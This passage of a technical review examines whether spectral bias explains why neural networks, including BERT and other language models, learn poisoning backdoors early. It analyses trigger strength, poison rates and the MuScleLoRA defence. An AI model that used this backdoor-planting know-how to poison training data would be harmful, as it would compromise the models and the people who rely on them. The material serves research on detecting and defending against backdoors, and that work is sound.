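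The exact eigenvalues are 0.226 for frequency 1, 0.056 for frequency 2, 0.011 for frequency 3 and 0.001 for frequency 10. By this formula, frequency 10 takes about 217 times as long as frequency 1, so the round figure of 100 in the worked example is too low. The constant part is a small exception to the low-to-high order, since its eigenvalue of 0.176 is slightly below that of frequency 1.

To test the k² rule, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The time grew as k^1.94 for networks with one and five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. For inputs on a sphere, theory predicts an exponent of 3, and they measured 2.87 for the shallow network and 3.13 for the residual one. If each input has d coordinates and unit length, the time should grow roughly as k^d. That rule describes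 large k and inputs that cover the whole sphere, so it can't be applied to photographs of digits by setting d = 784.

Basri and colleagues also show a network fitting a sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It matched the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs and the whole function after about 22,000. The k² rule predicts that the higher-frequency wave takes only about 12 times as long to learn as the lower one, so this example is better evidence for the order of learning than for the rate.

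One of their results shows that frequency alone doesn't determine how fast a network learns a component. Most networks have bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's weighted input and are unrelated to spectral bias. Without them, the network in this theory cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or higher. A ReLU unit without a bias term computes (w·x + |w·x|)/2. On the circle, w·x is a wave of frequency 1, and |w·x| contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points. No sum of such units can therefore produce cos(3θ).

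Basri and colleagues fitted a network without bias terms to 51 points from cos(3θ). Its output passed through all the points but swung wildly between them, because it was combining even frequencies. The network fitted the higher-frequency cos(4θ) without this problem. In further experiments, they trained the first layer on odd frequencies and stopped after 1,800 iterations on the circle because the error had hardly moved. Adding bias terms lets the network learn these frequencies. The eigenvalues determine how fast a network learns each frequency, and frequency predicts them well only for some network designs.

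Depth has a limited effect on how quickly the eigenvalues fall with frequency. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) computed the eigenvalues for fully connected networks of several depths in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*. At high frequencies, the eigenvalues fell at the same rate at every depth. At low frequencies, they fell more slowly in deeper networks, so those networks should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5.

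### Uneven data

Real datasets are denser in some regions than in others. In the kernel formula, every training sample near a point contributes to the change in the output there, so denser regions get a larger total correction at each step.

The 2020 paper works this out for inputs on the circle whose density p(x) is constant within each of several regions. The eigenfunctions v then satisfy

v″(x) = −(p/πλ) v(x).

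Inside a region of density p, the solution is a wave of frequency k = √(p/πλ), where k counts cycles around the full circle, so the eigenvalue is λ = p/(πk²). Training time is inversely proportional to λ, so it grows as k²/p. Halving the density increases training time as much as multiplying the frequency by √2 does.

In the worked example, a wave of frequency 1 needed 46 steps. In a region with a hundredth of the data density, it would need about 4,600 steps, as many as a wave of frequency 10 in the original region. So a network can fit rapid detail in a dense region before it fits the broad trend in a sparse one. Basri and colleagues show this with a target made of one slow and one fast wave. The network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave well in the sparse half of the data, by which time it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half.

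They also measured the effect of density directly by dividing the circle into three regions with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The network's convergence speeds had median ratios of 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. On a sphere, the effect was weaker than predicted. The network fitted the denser hemisphere 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast as the other when it was two, three and four times as dense. They attribute the shortfall to the sphere experiments' sensitivity to sampling. They proved the formula for the circle, but the one for the sphere is a conjecture based on simulations.

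The theory also extends to less regular data. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that most training sets are highly clustered, and proves that the bias persists for nonuniform data. In *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020) derive an exact equation for how each frequency evolves in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, without assumptions about the number or distribution of training samples. In their equation, high frequencies evolve polynomially or exponentially more slowly than low ones, depending on how smooth the activation function is.

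### The smoothness of the activation function

The role of smoothness is easiest to see without the kernel. A network with one input and one hidden layer computes a sum of terms a·σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function. The Fourier transform of the output is the sum of the transforms of these terms, so the output can contain a high frequency only if some of the terms do.

For tanh, the strength of frequency k in one unit is proportional to 1/sinh(πk/2|w|), which falls exponentially as k grows. The slowest and fastest waves in the target that Xu and colleagues used are sin(x) and sin(5x). A tanh unit with weight w = 5 contains about 7 times as much of the slow frequency as of the fast one. The ratio rises to about 560 with w = 1 and about 290,000 with w = 0.5, because a smaller weight stretches out the S-shaped curve and leaves very little rapid variation in it.

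The same factor enters the gradient. Squared loss equals the sum of the squared errors at each frequency, so Xu and colleagues split the gradient into one contribution per frequency. Each contribution is the remaining error at that frequency multiplied by how strongly the parameters affect that frequency. When the weights are small, the parameters affect low frequencies much more, so the low-frequency errors determine the direction of the update. Their theorem on small weights is based on this reasoning. They also prove that if the target has just two frequencies, the loss at the lower one falls faster for nearly all settings of sufficiently small weights.

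ReLU has a corner, so its frequency components fall only as 1/k² and the bias should be milder than for tanh. Hong and colleagues analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units, whose corners are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and train only the output weights. The eigenvalues that govern training then fall roughly as 1/k⁴. This is steeper than the 1/k² of Basri and colleagues because they train the first layer instead. The gradient for the first layer contains the slope of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1, while the gradient for the output weights contains ReLU itself, which has no jump and so has less high-frequency variation.

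In the network that Hong and colleagues analyse, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as n⁴. It is about 100 million with 100 units, and doubling the width multiplies it by 16, which agrees with their finding that wider ReLU networks of this type have a stronger bias. For Hat, the activation function that removed the bias in their experiments, the ratio stays bounded however wide the network is. Two neighbouring ReLU units are nearly identical over most of the interval, so producing rapid variation requires large, precisely balanced weights. Each Hat unit is nonzero only on a short stretch, so the network can adjust one stretch without disturbing the rest. The derivation applies at any width, not just in the infinite-width limit, but it holds the first layer fixed.

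### A bound on the spectrum of ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear inside each one. Rahaman and colleagues add up the Fourier transforms of these linear pieces and show that, in almost every direction, the network's frequency components shrink with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs. In directions at right angles to the boundaries, they can shrink as slowly as 1/k². With two inputs, doubling the frequency cuts a component to an eighth in most directions but only to a quarter in the slowest case.

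The numerator of this expression is at most N × L, where N is the number of linear regions and L is the steepest slope of the function in any of them. L is at most the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Weights start small and grow gradually, so early in training this bound tightly limits the strength of the network's high-frequency components. In the sine-wave experiments, the weight matrices grew as the networks fitted higher frequencies.

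Rahaman and colleagues' bound covers networks of any depth and width and does not require lazy training. But it is only an upper limit, so it does not establish whether or when a network whose weights have grown enough to express high frequencies will do so. Rahaman and colleagues also argue that the error at frequency k changes at a rate that falls with k, but this too gives only an upper limit on the rate and does not determine when each frequency is learned. Basri and colleagues object that the analysis does not predict convergence speeds and that it assumes the network outputs zero outside a bounded region.

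### The bias towards directions of large variation

The kernel argument also applies to a linear model, f(x) = w·x. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ, and the eigenvalues measure the variance of the data along its principal components. A linear model therefore learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, learning along it takes 100 times as many steps.

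Hacohen and Weinshall prove that this carries over to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. If the hidden layers are wide enough and the learning rate η is small, the weights along the j-th component after t steps are approximately

wⱼ(t) = (1 − ηLdⱼ)ᵗ wⱼ(0) + [1 − (1 − ηLdⱼ)ᵗ] wⱼ*,

where L is now the number of layers, dⱼ is the variation along the component and wⱼ* is the best value of the weights. They call this the principal components bias. The formula holds early in training, and a more complicated version in which dⱼ still governs the speed holds for longer. The labels enter only through wⱼ*.

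The effect is partial in ordinary nonlinear networks. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 convolutional networks on the small-mammals dataset and tested them on images that retained only the leading components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then declined when the images retained 1 or 10 components, but it kept rising for longer when they retained 100 or 1,000. The networks seem to have relied on the leading components at first and added the others later.

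This bias may also explain why networks take longer to fit random labels. The classes in natural images often differ along the leading components, but randomly labeled classes do not, so fitting them requires the minor components. Hacohen and Weinshall found that linear networks fit shuffled labels more slowly than real ones, and that the difference vanished when they rescaled the images to vary equally in all directions. For nonlinear networks, they built two-class datasets that a straight boundary could separate using only the first 10, 50 or 500 components. The networks learned faster when the boundary needed fewer components, and it made little difference whether the labels came from real or shuffled classes.

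### How far the theory reaches

The proofs assume very wide networks. The convergence theorem that Basri and colleagues used in 2019 requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of samples, and their 2020 theorem for deep networks requires the 24th power. For 100 samples, these are 10¹⁴ and 10⁴⁸ units, before counting other factors. Networks evidently don't need to be this wide, since the shallow networks in the circle experiments followed the predictions closely with 4,000 units for 1,001 samples.

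The theory also assumes squared loss, which keeps the equations linear because the correction from each sample is proportional to its error. With cross-entropy, the correction depends on the gap between the predicted probability and the label, and fades once the network is confidently right. The different patterns of error then no longer shrink independently. Basri and colleagues tried cross-entropy on a two-class version of the circle task and found that training time grew as k to the power 2.34, so low frequencies were still learned first, although the theory did not cover this case. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves results for a large class of loss functions and for multilayer networks, with separate theorems for the initial, intermediate and final stages of training.

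Lazy training is the assumption that matters most for backdoors. If K is fixed, the network's measure of similarity between any two inputs stays the same throughout training. Practical networks change their internal features as they learn, which changes K, so a pattern that began with a small eigenvalue can end up with a large one. Basri and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether lazy training can fully explain how networks perform, and cite evidence that kernel models do somewhat worse than ordinary networks. Their earlier paper leaves open whether such results apply to large practical systems.

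The meaning of "frequency" is less clear on real data. The eigenvectors are waves when the inputs are spread evenly on a circle, but for a set of photographs they are patterns that depend on the network and the dataset. The theory still predicts that the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Calling those patterns low-frequency requires a separate measurement. Otherwise, "low-frequency" would only mean "has a large eigenvalue", and the claim that networks learn low frequencies first would be true by definition.

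### What this implies for a small group of poisoned samples

Under a fixed kernel, poisoned examples are fitted slowly because they are rare. A copied stop sign with a small yellow square and the label "speed limit" is very close in pixel space to the original stop sign, which has a different label. The updates for the two images therefore mostly cancel, as in the two-sample example, and fitting is slow. If the trigger is large enough to move the poisoned images well away from the clean ones, they form their own region, where the labels can be uniform. The density result still predicts slow fitting there because the region is sparse.

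Gradient descent also learns faster along principal components with larger variance. If a fraction q of the images carry a trigger of length s in pixel space, and the trigger is unrelated to the rest of the image, it adds q(1 − q)s² to the variance along the trigger's direction. This is 0.09s² at a poison rate of 10%, about 0.01s² at 1% and about 0.001s² at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the poison rate therefore makes learning along this direction roughly ten times slower, unless the clean images already vary a lot in the same direction.

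The poisoned samples do have the advantage that they all need the same correction. Suppose, as a simplification, that m poisoned samples share a trigger feature that adds s² to the kernel between any two of them and nothing elsewhere. The pattern in which all m have the same error then has eigenvalue ms². Likewise, a clean feature of strength c shared by M samples has eigenvalue Mc². With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean images in a class, the network learns the trigger ten times more slowly if the two features are equally strong. For the network to learn both at the same speed, the trigger feature must be about 3.2 times as strong as the clean one, or ten times as strong if there are only 50 poisoned images.

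If the 500 images had wrong labels but no feature in common, each would have an eigenvalue of only s², and the network would take 500 times as long to fit them as to fit the trigger. Real networks do fit random label errors late. When Basri and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with half the labels randomly changed, its accuracy on clean test images rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect networks to learn a backdoor before they memorise scattered label errors, but much less reason to expect them to learn it before the clean classes, which have far more samples. For that to happen, the trigger feature would have to be strong from the start or become strong as the network learns features, a change that a fixed kernel cannot describe.

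## Whether the rule a trigger teaches is a low-frequency function

The argument's second claim is that the backdoor mapping is lower in frequency than the clean mapping. The main direct evidence is a pilot experiment in which Wu and colleagues measured both mappings while training BERT on poisoned film reviews. How they divided the data may account for much of their result, and a simple geometric argument suggests that a faint trigger needs a high-frequency rule. Two theories from 2026 explain why backdoors are easy to learn, and neither relies on mapping frequency.

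### The pilot experiment

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier observation that a language model's error falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. They used SST-2, a dataset of 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative and averaging about 19 words. They poisoned one copy with rare letter strings such as "cf" and "mn", and another with the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Their default poison rate was 10%, and they trained BERT for ten epochs.

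During training they separated the clean samples from the poisoned ones and applied the Gaussian filter to the network's outputs. To measure the distance between sentences, they joined all of BERT's word vectors for each sentence into one long list and compared the lists entry by entry. They set the filter's width δ to 4 and assumed that the word vectors stay the same during training. For each mapping they then computed a low-frequency ratio and a high-frequency ratio,

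LFR = ‖y(low)‖ / ‖y‖ and HFR = ‖y(high)‖ / ‖y‖,

where y is the network's output.

Both mappings were mostly low-frequency. The backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training and was higher than the clean mapping's. The clean mapping's high-frequency ratio rose gradually, and the backdoor mapping's high-frequency ratio was typically about two orders of magnitude lower.

Wu and colleagues also tracked the relative error of each part against the true labels, as Xu and colleagues had done for images. The low-frequency error fell faster than the high-frequency error. For the backdoor mapping, the low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly to a small value, whereas for the clean mapping it declined gradually. (They describe the outputs as logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and the labels as zeros and ones. Logits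 have no reason to settle at 0 and 1, so the size of these errors is hard to interpret unless the researchers converted the scores first.)

They conclude that BERT learns the backdoor mapping faster because the mapping is lower in frequency, and they base a defence on this. The idea is plausible because the backdoor mapping sends many inputs to a single output, which makes it a constant function, and a constant has the lowest possible frequency.

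### A constant target has no high frequencies

However, any set of samples with a single label would give the same result. The filter takes averages, and the average of identical numbers is that same number. If the filter runs over the poisoned samples alone, the target function has a low-frequency ratio of exactly 1 and a high-frequency ratio of 0, whatever the trigger is. A network that has learned the target label will have nearly the same ratios. This objection is an inference from the filter's formula, and Wu and colleagues do not report it.

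For example, suppose a trained network gives each review a single score, 3 for positive and −3 for negative. If every poisoned review scores 3, every average is 3 and the high-frequency part is zero. A random scatter of 1% in the scores would raise the high-frequency ratio to about 0.01. For a clean positive review whose neighbours, by weight, are 80% positive and 20% negative, the average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. The high-frequency part is then 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, and the ratio is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. This is about 40 times the ratio for the poisoned reviews, although the only relevant difference between the sets is that the clean one contains both labels.

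The changes during training also fit this explanation. An untrained classifier probably gives similar outputs for all sentences, so both mappings would start with little high-frequency content. As the network learns to separate positive from negative reviews, the clean outputs spread out and their high-frequency ratio rises, while the poisoned outputs move together from one value to another.

The measurement would mean little if the filter ran over one label at a time. If 692 random clean reviews were all relabelled as positive, with no trigger added, the network could fit the originally negative ones only by memorising them one by one, which requires a very irregular function. Yet a filter run over those 692 reviews alone would again give the target a low-frequency ratio of 1.

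It is unclear whether Wu and colleagues ran the filter this way. In their main text, they describe extracting the frequency parts of the clean mapping from the clean data and those of the backdoor mapping from the poisoned data. In their appendix, they instead write the average as a sum over the entire training dataset. Their error formula is more consistent with the appendix, because it divides by the high-frequency part of the true labels. Over poisoned samples alone, that part is zero, so the formula is undefined. They do not mention this problem, so they may have filtered all the samples together, or rounding errors may have kept the divisor slightly above zero.

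A second problem with both versions is that each sample is included in its own average. It has a weight of 1, while a neighbour at distance D has a weight of exp(−D²/8) when δ is 4. If the neighbours are far enough away, the average is almost entirely the sample's own output, and the low-frequency ratio approaches 1 for any function. The table gives a sample's share of its own average when all the other samples in its set are equally far away, assuming 692 poisoned and 6,228 clean sentences.

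| Squared distance to the others | Own share, clean set | Own share, poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| 80 | 78.0% | 97.0% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 99.98% |

At a squared distance of 80, the other points contribute 22% of the average in the clean set but only 3% in the smaller, poisoned set. If neighbours disagreed equally in both sets, the poisoned set's high-frequency ratio would therefore be about seven times lower. Xu and colleagues tried a range of widths, but Wu and colleagues give only one.

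The most informative control would be to run the same filter over 692 clean positive reviews and compare their high-frequency ratio with that of the 692 poisoned reviews. If the two ratios are similar, the low ratio comes from having one label and is not evidence about triggers. There is some reason to expect this, because Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that changes which improve a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to raise the frequency of the learned function overall but lower it near the examples of each class. A single class would therefore probably look smoother than a mixture of classes even in an unpoisoned dataset.

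The alternative is to filter clean and poisoned samples together, leave each sample out of its own average, and repeat the measurement at several filter widths. This would test spectral bias more directly, since the network has to learn one function that fits both groups. A poisoned review would then count as high-frequency if it had many close neighbours with the opposite label, which depends on how far the trigger moves it.

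### How far the trigger moves an input

The length of a trigger, s, is the distance between an input and its triggered copy. For the attack to work, the network's output must change from the original class to the target class over that distance. The lowest-frequency wave that can go from its lowest to its highest point over a distance s has a wavelength of 2s and a frequency of 1/(2s). Faint triggers, for which s is small, therefore require a high mapping frequency, while strong triggers require only a low one, even though both send every triggered input to the same label.

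A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, taken here to run from 0 to 1. The length of a trigger is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to these numbers. The figures below are illustrative, and the last row treats replacing one photograph with another as if it were a trigger.

| Change to the image | Length s | Frequency 1/(2s) |
|---|---|---|
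| Every value by 2/255 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Each value in a 3 × 3 square by 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| Every value by 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.045 |
| Every value by 0.3, as between two unrelated photographs | 16.6 | 0.030 |

With the classic trigger, a small square in the corner, the network has to flip its output over about a sixth of the distance between two unrelated photographs. By this measure, the trigger's rule is higher in frequency than a boundary between well-separated clean classes. The faint pattern in the first row needs a frequency six times that of the square. In the previous section's simplified kernel calculation, the shared error on m poisoned samples had the eigenvalue ms², so a trigger one-sixth as long would take about 36 times as many steps to learn.

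Filtering all the samples together would detect this effect. Suppose 900 clean negative reviews, labeled 0, lie at one point, and 100 poisoned copies, labeled 1, lie a distance s away. With δ = 4, the high-frequency part of each poisoned label is as follows.

| Distance s | Weight of each clean sample | High-frequency part, all samples | High-frequency part, poisoned samples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
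| 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0 |

The backdoor rule goes from almost entirely high-frequency to almost entirely low-frequency as the trigger gets longer. Applying the filter to the poisoned samples alone gives zero every time.

Research on backdoor defences expresses the same idea using Lipschitz constants. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) defines a function's Lipschitz constant as, in effect, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If the output must change by 1 over a distance s, this constant is at least 1/s. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a backdoor detector, notes that a small trigger able to change the output can be related to a high Lipschitz constant. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves for a kernel model that a poison's contribution to the curvature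 of the loss with respect to the input grows with the square of the poison's effect on the output.

However, a steep function doesn't necessarily oscillate. If clean images hardly vary along the direction of the trigger, the network needs no more than half a wave there, which a linear detector with one large weight can produce. The checkerboard detector described earlier works this way. A faint trigger then requires the network to build up a large weight, not to produce many waves. Frequency in pixel space can also exaggerate how hard the trigger is to learn if the images lie on a surface with a complicated shape, as Rahaman and colleagues showed in a simpler case with flower-shaped curves.

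Distances between images can also change inside the network. Training may amplify a trigger that is faint in pixel space until the triggered images are far from their originals in a hidden layer. The last layers would then have an easy, low-frequency function to fit. But this amplification would result from learning the trigger, so it could not explain why the network began to learn it.

### Word, sentence and style triggers

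The main experiments by Wu and colleagues include two subtler triggers, one that paraphrases a text into a fixed grammatical pattern and one that rewrites it in the style of the Bible. On SST-2, the style trigger had the lowest attack success rate of the four triggers, at 77%, against at least 93% for the others. Their defence was also least effective against it. They suggest that this may be because its backdoor mapping is higher in frequency, but their pilot experiment measured only word and sentence triggers.

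The suggestion is reasonable, but it conflicts with the idea that a backdoor mapping is low-frequency because it has one output. A style trigger also has one output, so if that were enough, the rule for biblical style would have as low a frequency as the rule for "cf". The two rules can differ in frequency only if the measurement accounts for how the triggered texts relate to the clean ones.

Trigger length explains some of the results on text. The word trigger reached only 3.3% attack success on Lingspam, a dataset of emails averaging 695 words, while the sentence trigger reached 86%. The grammatical and style triggers, which altered every sentence of the email, reached 99% and 92%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the long texts made it hard for BERT to connect the trigger words with the target label. This would be expected if a few extra words change the representation of a long email only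 slightly.

Yet length alone can't explain the style trigger, because rewriting a whole sentence changes nearly every word and so moves the input much further than adding "cf" does. The style trigger lacks a consistent direction, since the words it changes differ from one sentence to the next. A network can't detect it from one fixed change in the word vectors and has to recognise style as a feature. The movement shared by all the triggered inputs probably matters more than the total movement. That would fit the results on larger models, which presumably represent style better before training on the poisoned reviews begins. With the style trigger, attack success on SST-2 was 99.7% for GPT2-XL and 98.6% for Llama 2, about as high as with the other triggers.

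The distance in the pilot experiment can also exaggerate the effect of inserted words. It compares sentences position by position, and Wu and colleagues inserted their triggers at random positions. Adding one word near the beginning shifts every later word by one position, so the filter compares each of them with a different word in the original. A poisoned review can therefore lie far from its clean original even if a reader would hardly notice the change. This makes the trigger look long, and so low-frequency, for reasons that may have little to do with what BERT learns.

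### Smoothness around triggered images

Independent measurements on images support a narrower version of the low-frequency claim. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested the common intuition that a poisoned image lies close to its original class, so the network's decisions around it should be unstable. They added random noise to a test image 250 times and recorded how often the network chose each class. From these proportions pₖ they computed the entropy,

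W = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero if the network always chooses the same class and largest if it chooses every class equally often.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, W was much lower around images with the trigger than around clean images. A pattern the network had not trained on did not lower W. The better a network had learned the trigger, the smoother it tended to be, meaning that noise changed its answer less. The correlation between W and the backdoor's accuracy was −0.58 across networks and target classes on Fashion-MNIST, and −0.77 across networks on CIFAR-10.

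This is compatible with the argument from trigger length, because random noise barely moves an image in the direction in which the output has to flip. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves the image by about 5.5 in total. Almost all of that movement is at right angles to any particular trigger, and the typical movement along the trigger's direction is only 0.1. The square in the earlier example has a length of 2.6, so the noise rarely removes it. The learned function can therefore be flat in nearly every direction around a triggered image and still be steep in the direction that leads back to the clean image.

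Grosse and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a trained network for a small pattern that sends all images to one class. The patterns it found produced the same smoothness as backdoor triggers, including in networks trained on clean data. A strong feature that overrides everything else in the image seems to be enough to produce smoothness, whether or not anyone planted it. All these measurements were made on finished networks, so they do not establish that the network learned the smooth part first.

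Their experiments contain a hint that stronger triggers are easier to learn. With 15% of the training data poisoned, 4 of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained on a small trigger did worse on it than random guessing, while all 12 trained on a larger one learned it very well. Each backdoor in this comparison gave all its poisoned samples the same target, so a filter applied only to the poisoned samples could not have predicted the difference.

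### Trigger strength, poison rate and feature learning

Two theories from 2026 explain how well a model learns a trigger, and neither uses the trigger's mapping frequency. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) ask how strong a trigger must be for a given poison rate. Their data consist of two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction v, and gives them the other class's label. The classes are equally large, so the poison rate over the whole dataset is π/2.

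Their model is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared part,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The direction u is the feature the neuron responds to, and β is how strongly it responds. With β = 0 the model is linear, and this case represents lazy training. To represent feature learning, u is pointed at the trigger, after adjusting for how much the data vary in each direction, and the other parameters are fitted.

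In the linear case, the poisoned samples shift the weights towards the target class by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, which changes its score by an amount proportional to πα². To keep this change constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2). The πα² scaling matches that of the eigenvalue ms² in the kernel calculation.

With feature learning, the poisoned samples also give the squared part a strength β that grows as πα². A triggered input has a squared feature value of about α², so its score changes in proportion to πα⁴. The required trigger strength α therefore grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poison becomes 100 times rarer, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the model that learns the feature. These rules hold when the poison is rare and the trigger direction is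 unrelated to the difference between the classes. In both models, the loss in clean accuracy has no first-order term in π.

The network's features need not match the trigger exactly. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent, u reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum overlap with the trigger. In their theory, the squared part matters more than the linear part once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% for π = 1% and 10% for π = 0.01%. A feature frozen in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically have an overlap of about 2%, so it would hardly help.

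Seddik and Seddik therefore expect a backdoor to need the strongest trigger under lazy training, the regime that the best-developed theory of spectral bias assumes. Spectral bias does not predict this. Seddik and Seddik compared a neural network trained in both regimes on synthetic data and three image datasets, and the feature-learning version needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate they tried. On data modelled on two MNIST digits, the squared neuron had an attack success rate of 97% at π = 1% and α = 1, while the linear model had 15%. If low mapping frequency were the main reason that networks learn backdoors easily, freezing the features should not make such a large difference.

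The evidence for the exact exponents is narrower. Seddik and Seddik fitted them for values of π between 1% and 36%, using artificial points with the same means and variances as the image datasets instead of the images. In the main theory they assumed a fixed feature direction, and they analysed the best-fitting parameters, not how training reaches them.

They present the result as a possible mechanism for a finding by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a large language model stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. The theory only partly explains this finding. If the corpus grows 16-fold and the number of poisoned documents does not, the poison rate π falls 16-fold, and the trigger must become twice as strong even with feature learning. For the same number of documents to work with an unchanged trigger, the required trigger strength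 would have to depend even less on the poison rate.

### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) separates the strength of the trigger in the training data from its strength at test time. It varies the training strength α and holds the test strength fixed, since a real trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, has a limited size. The theory covers linear classifiers such as logistic regression, with data in two Gaussian clouds and comparable numbers of input coordinates and samples.

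For squared loss, the weight that the classifier places on the trigger direction is approximately

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C depend on the data, the poison rate and the regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The weight rises with α at first, reaches a peak at α = √(B/C), and then falls. Setting A, B and C to 1 shows what happens.

| Training strength α | Weight h | Effect on a poisoned training sample, αh | Effect of a test trigger of strength 1 |
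|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A very strong trigger during training moves the poisoned samples so far that even a small weight gives them the target label. This makes the samples easier to fit, but the same small weight has little effect on the weaker trigger used at test time. A model can therefore fit the poisoned samples easily even when the attack works poorly, although the early-learning argument tends to treat ease of fitting and attack success as the same quantity.

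Clean accuracy rises with α as well. With a very weak trigger, the poisoned samples are little more than ordinary samples with wrong labels, and the classifier has to trade off fitting them against fitting the clean data. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can fit them separately. Flynn and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise from limited data, and in their theory the improvement disappears when samples vastly outnumber input coordinates. In their CIFAR-10 example, this noise made up about 20% of the variance of the classifier's scores.

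Their theory is about linear models, but they found the same pattern in ResNet-18. They trained it on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 5% poison rate and a 2 × 2 pixel trigger in one corner, and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training trigger's strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell.

The trigger-length argument can explain part of this. If the network learns a gradual slope that reaches the target label at a distance α, a test trigger much shorter than α moves the output only part of the way to that label. But the argument does not predict the rise in clean accuracy or the position of the peak. According to the formula, when poison is rare, the peak occurs at a strength proportional to the poison rate to the power −1/2, as in Seddik and Seddik's linear model.

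Flynn and colleagues also predict that, at a fixed strength, a trigger has the most effect along the direction where clean data vary least, because the clean data obscure it least there. Seddik and Seddik describe triggers along high-variance directions as more effective, but their own formula implies the opposite, so the two theories agree on this point. The principal components bias described earlier favours high-variance directions, so a network could be slow to start learning along a low-variance direction and still end up with a strong backdoor there.

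Both theories describe models at the end of training, so neither establishes that the network learns the backdoor before the clean classes. Varying the poison rate with a fixed trigger would help to separate them from the frequency explanation, because the length of the trigger, and so the frequency that the rule requires, would stay the same. If the network learned the rule much more slowly as the poison became rarer, the frequency of the rule could not explain the slowdown.

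## Training methods that slow the learning of the trigger

A defence that changes how a network trains can also test why networks learn backdoors early. If they do so because the backdoor mapping is low in frequency, then changing which frequencies they learn first should weaken the backdoor. This would be stronger evidence than the pilot experiment with BERT, provided the defence changes only the order in which the network learns frequencies. MuScleLoRA, which Wu and colleagues built on that experiment, is the most direct attempt at such a test, but it changes three things at once.

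### How MuScleLoRA works

MuScleLoRA (Multi-Scale Low-Rank Adaptation) starts from a pretrained language model. The defender freezes the model's weights and adds a small number of trainable ones to each attention layer. A linear layer turns a list x of d numbers into W₀x. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply, adds a correction:

h = W₀x + RLx.

The matrix L shrinks x to a few numbers, and R expands them back to d numbers. In BERT, d is 768 and L shrinks x to eight numbers, so the correction has about 12,000 trainable weights, while W₀ has about 590,000 weights. Earlier work had suggested that a model restricted in this way has less spare capacity for learning a backdoor.

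In the second-to-last linear layer, Wu and colleagues also multiply the short list, entry by entry, by a list S of scaling factors:

h = W₀x + R(Lx ⊙ S).

For BERT, the factors are 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. Stretching an input lowers the frequency of the function the network has to learn. Suppose f(x) completes 20 cycles as x goes from 0 to 1. If the network receives z = 20x instead, it has to learn a function of z that completes only one cycle per unit. In general, scaling the input by a factor s turns f into g(z) = f(z/s), and a wave of frequency k in f has frequency k/s in g. Wu and colleagues reason that the clean mapping has more high-frequency content, so it benefits most from the stretching and can catch up with the backdoor mapping. They use several factors to cover different frequency bands.

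The third component, gradient alignment, requires trusted data: 96 samples for BERT and 128 for the larger models. At each step, the defender computes a gradient g on a batch of suspect data and a gradient g_c on a batch of trusted data, and combines them:

gₐ = (|g·g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

ĝ = (1 − μ)gₐ + μg.

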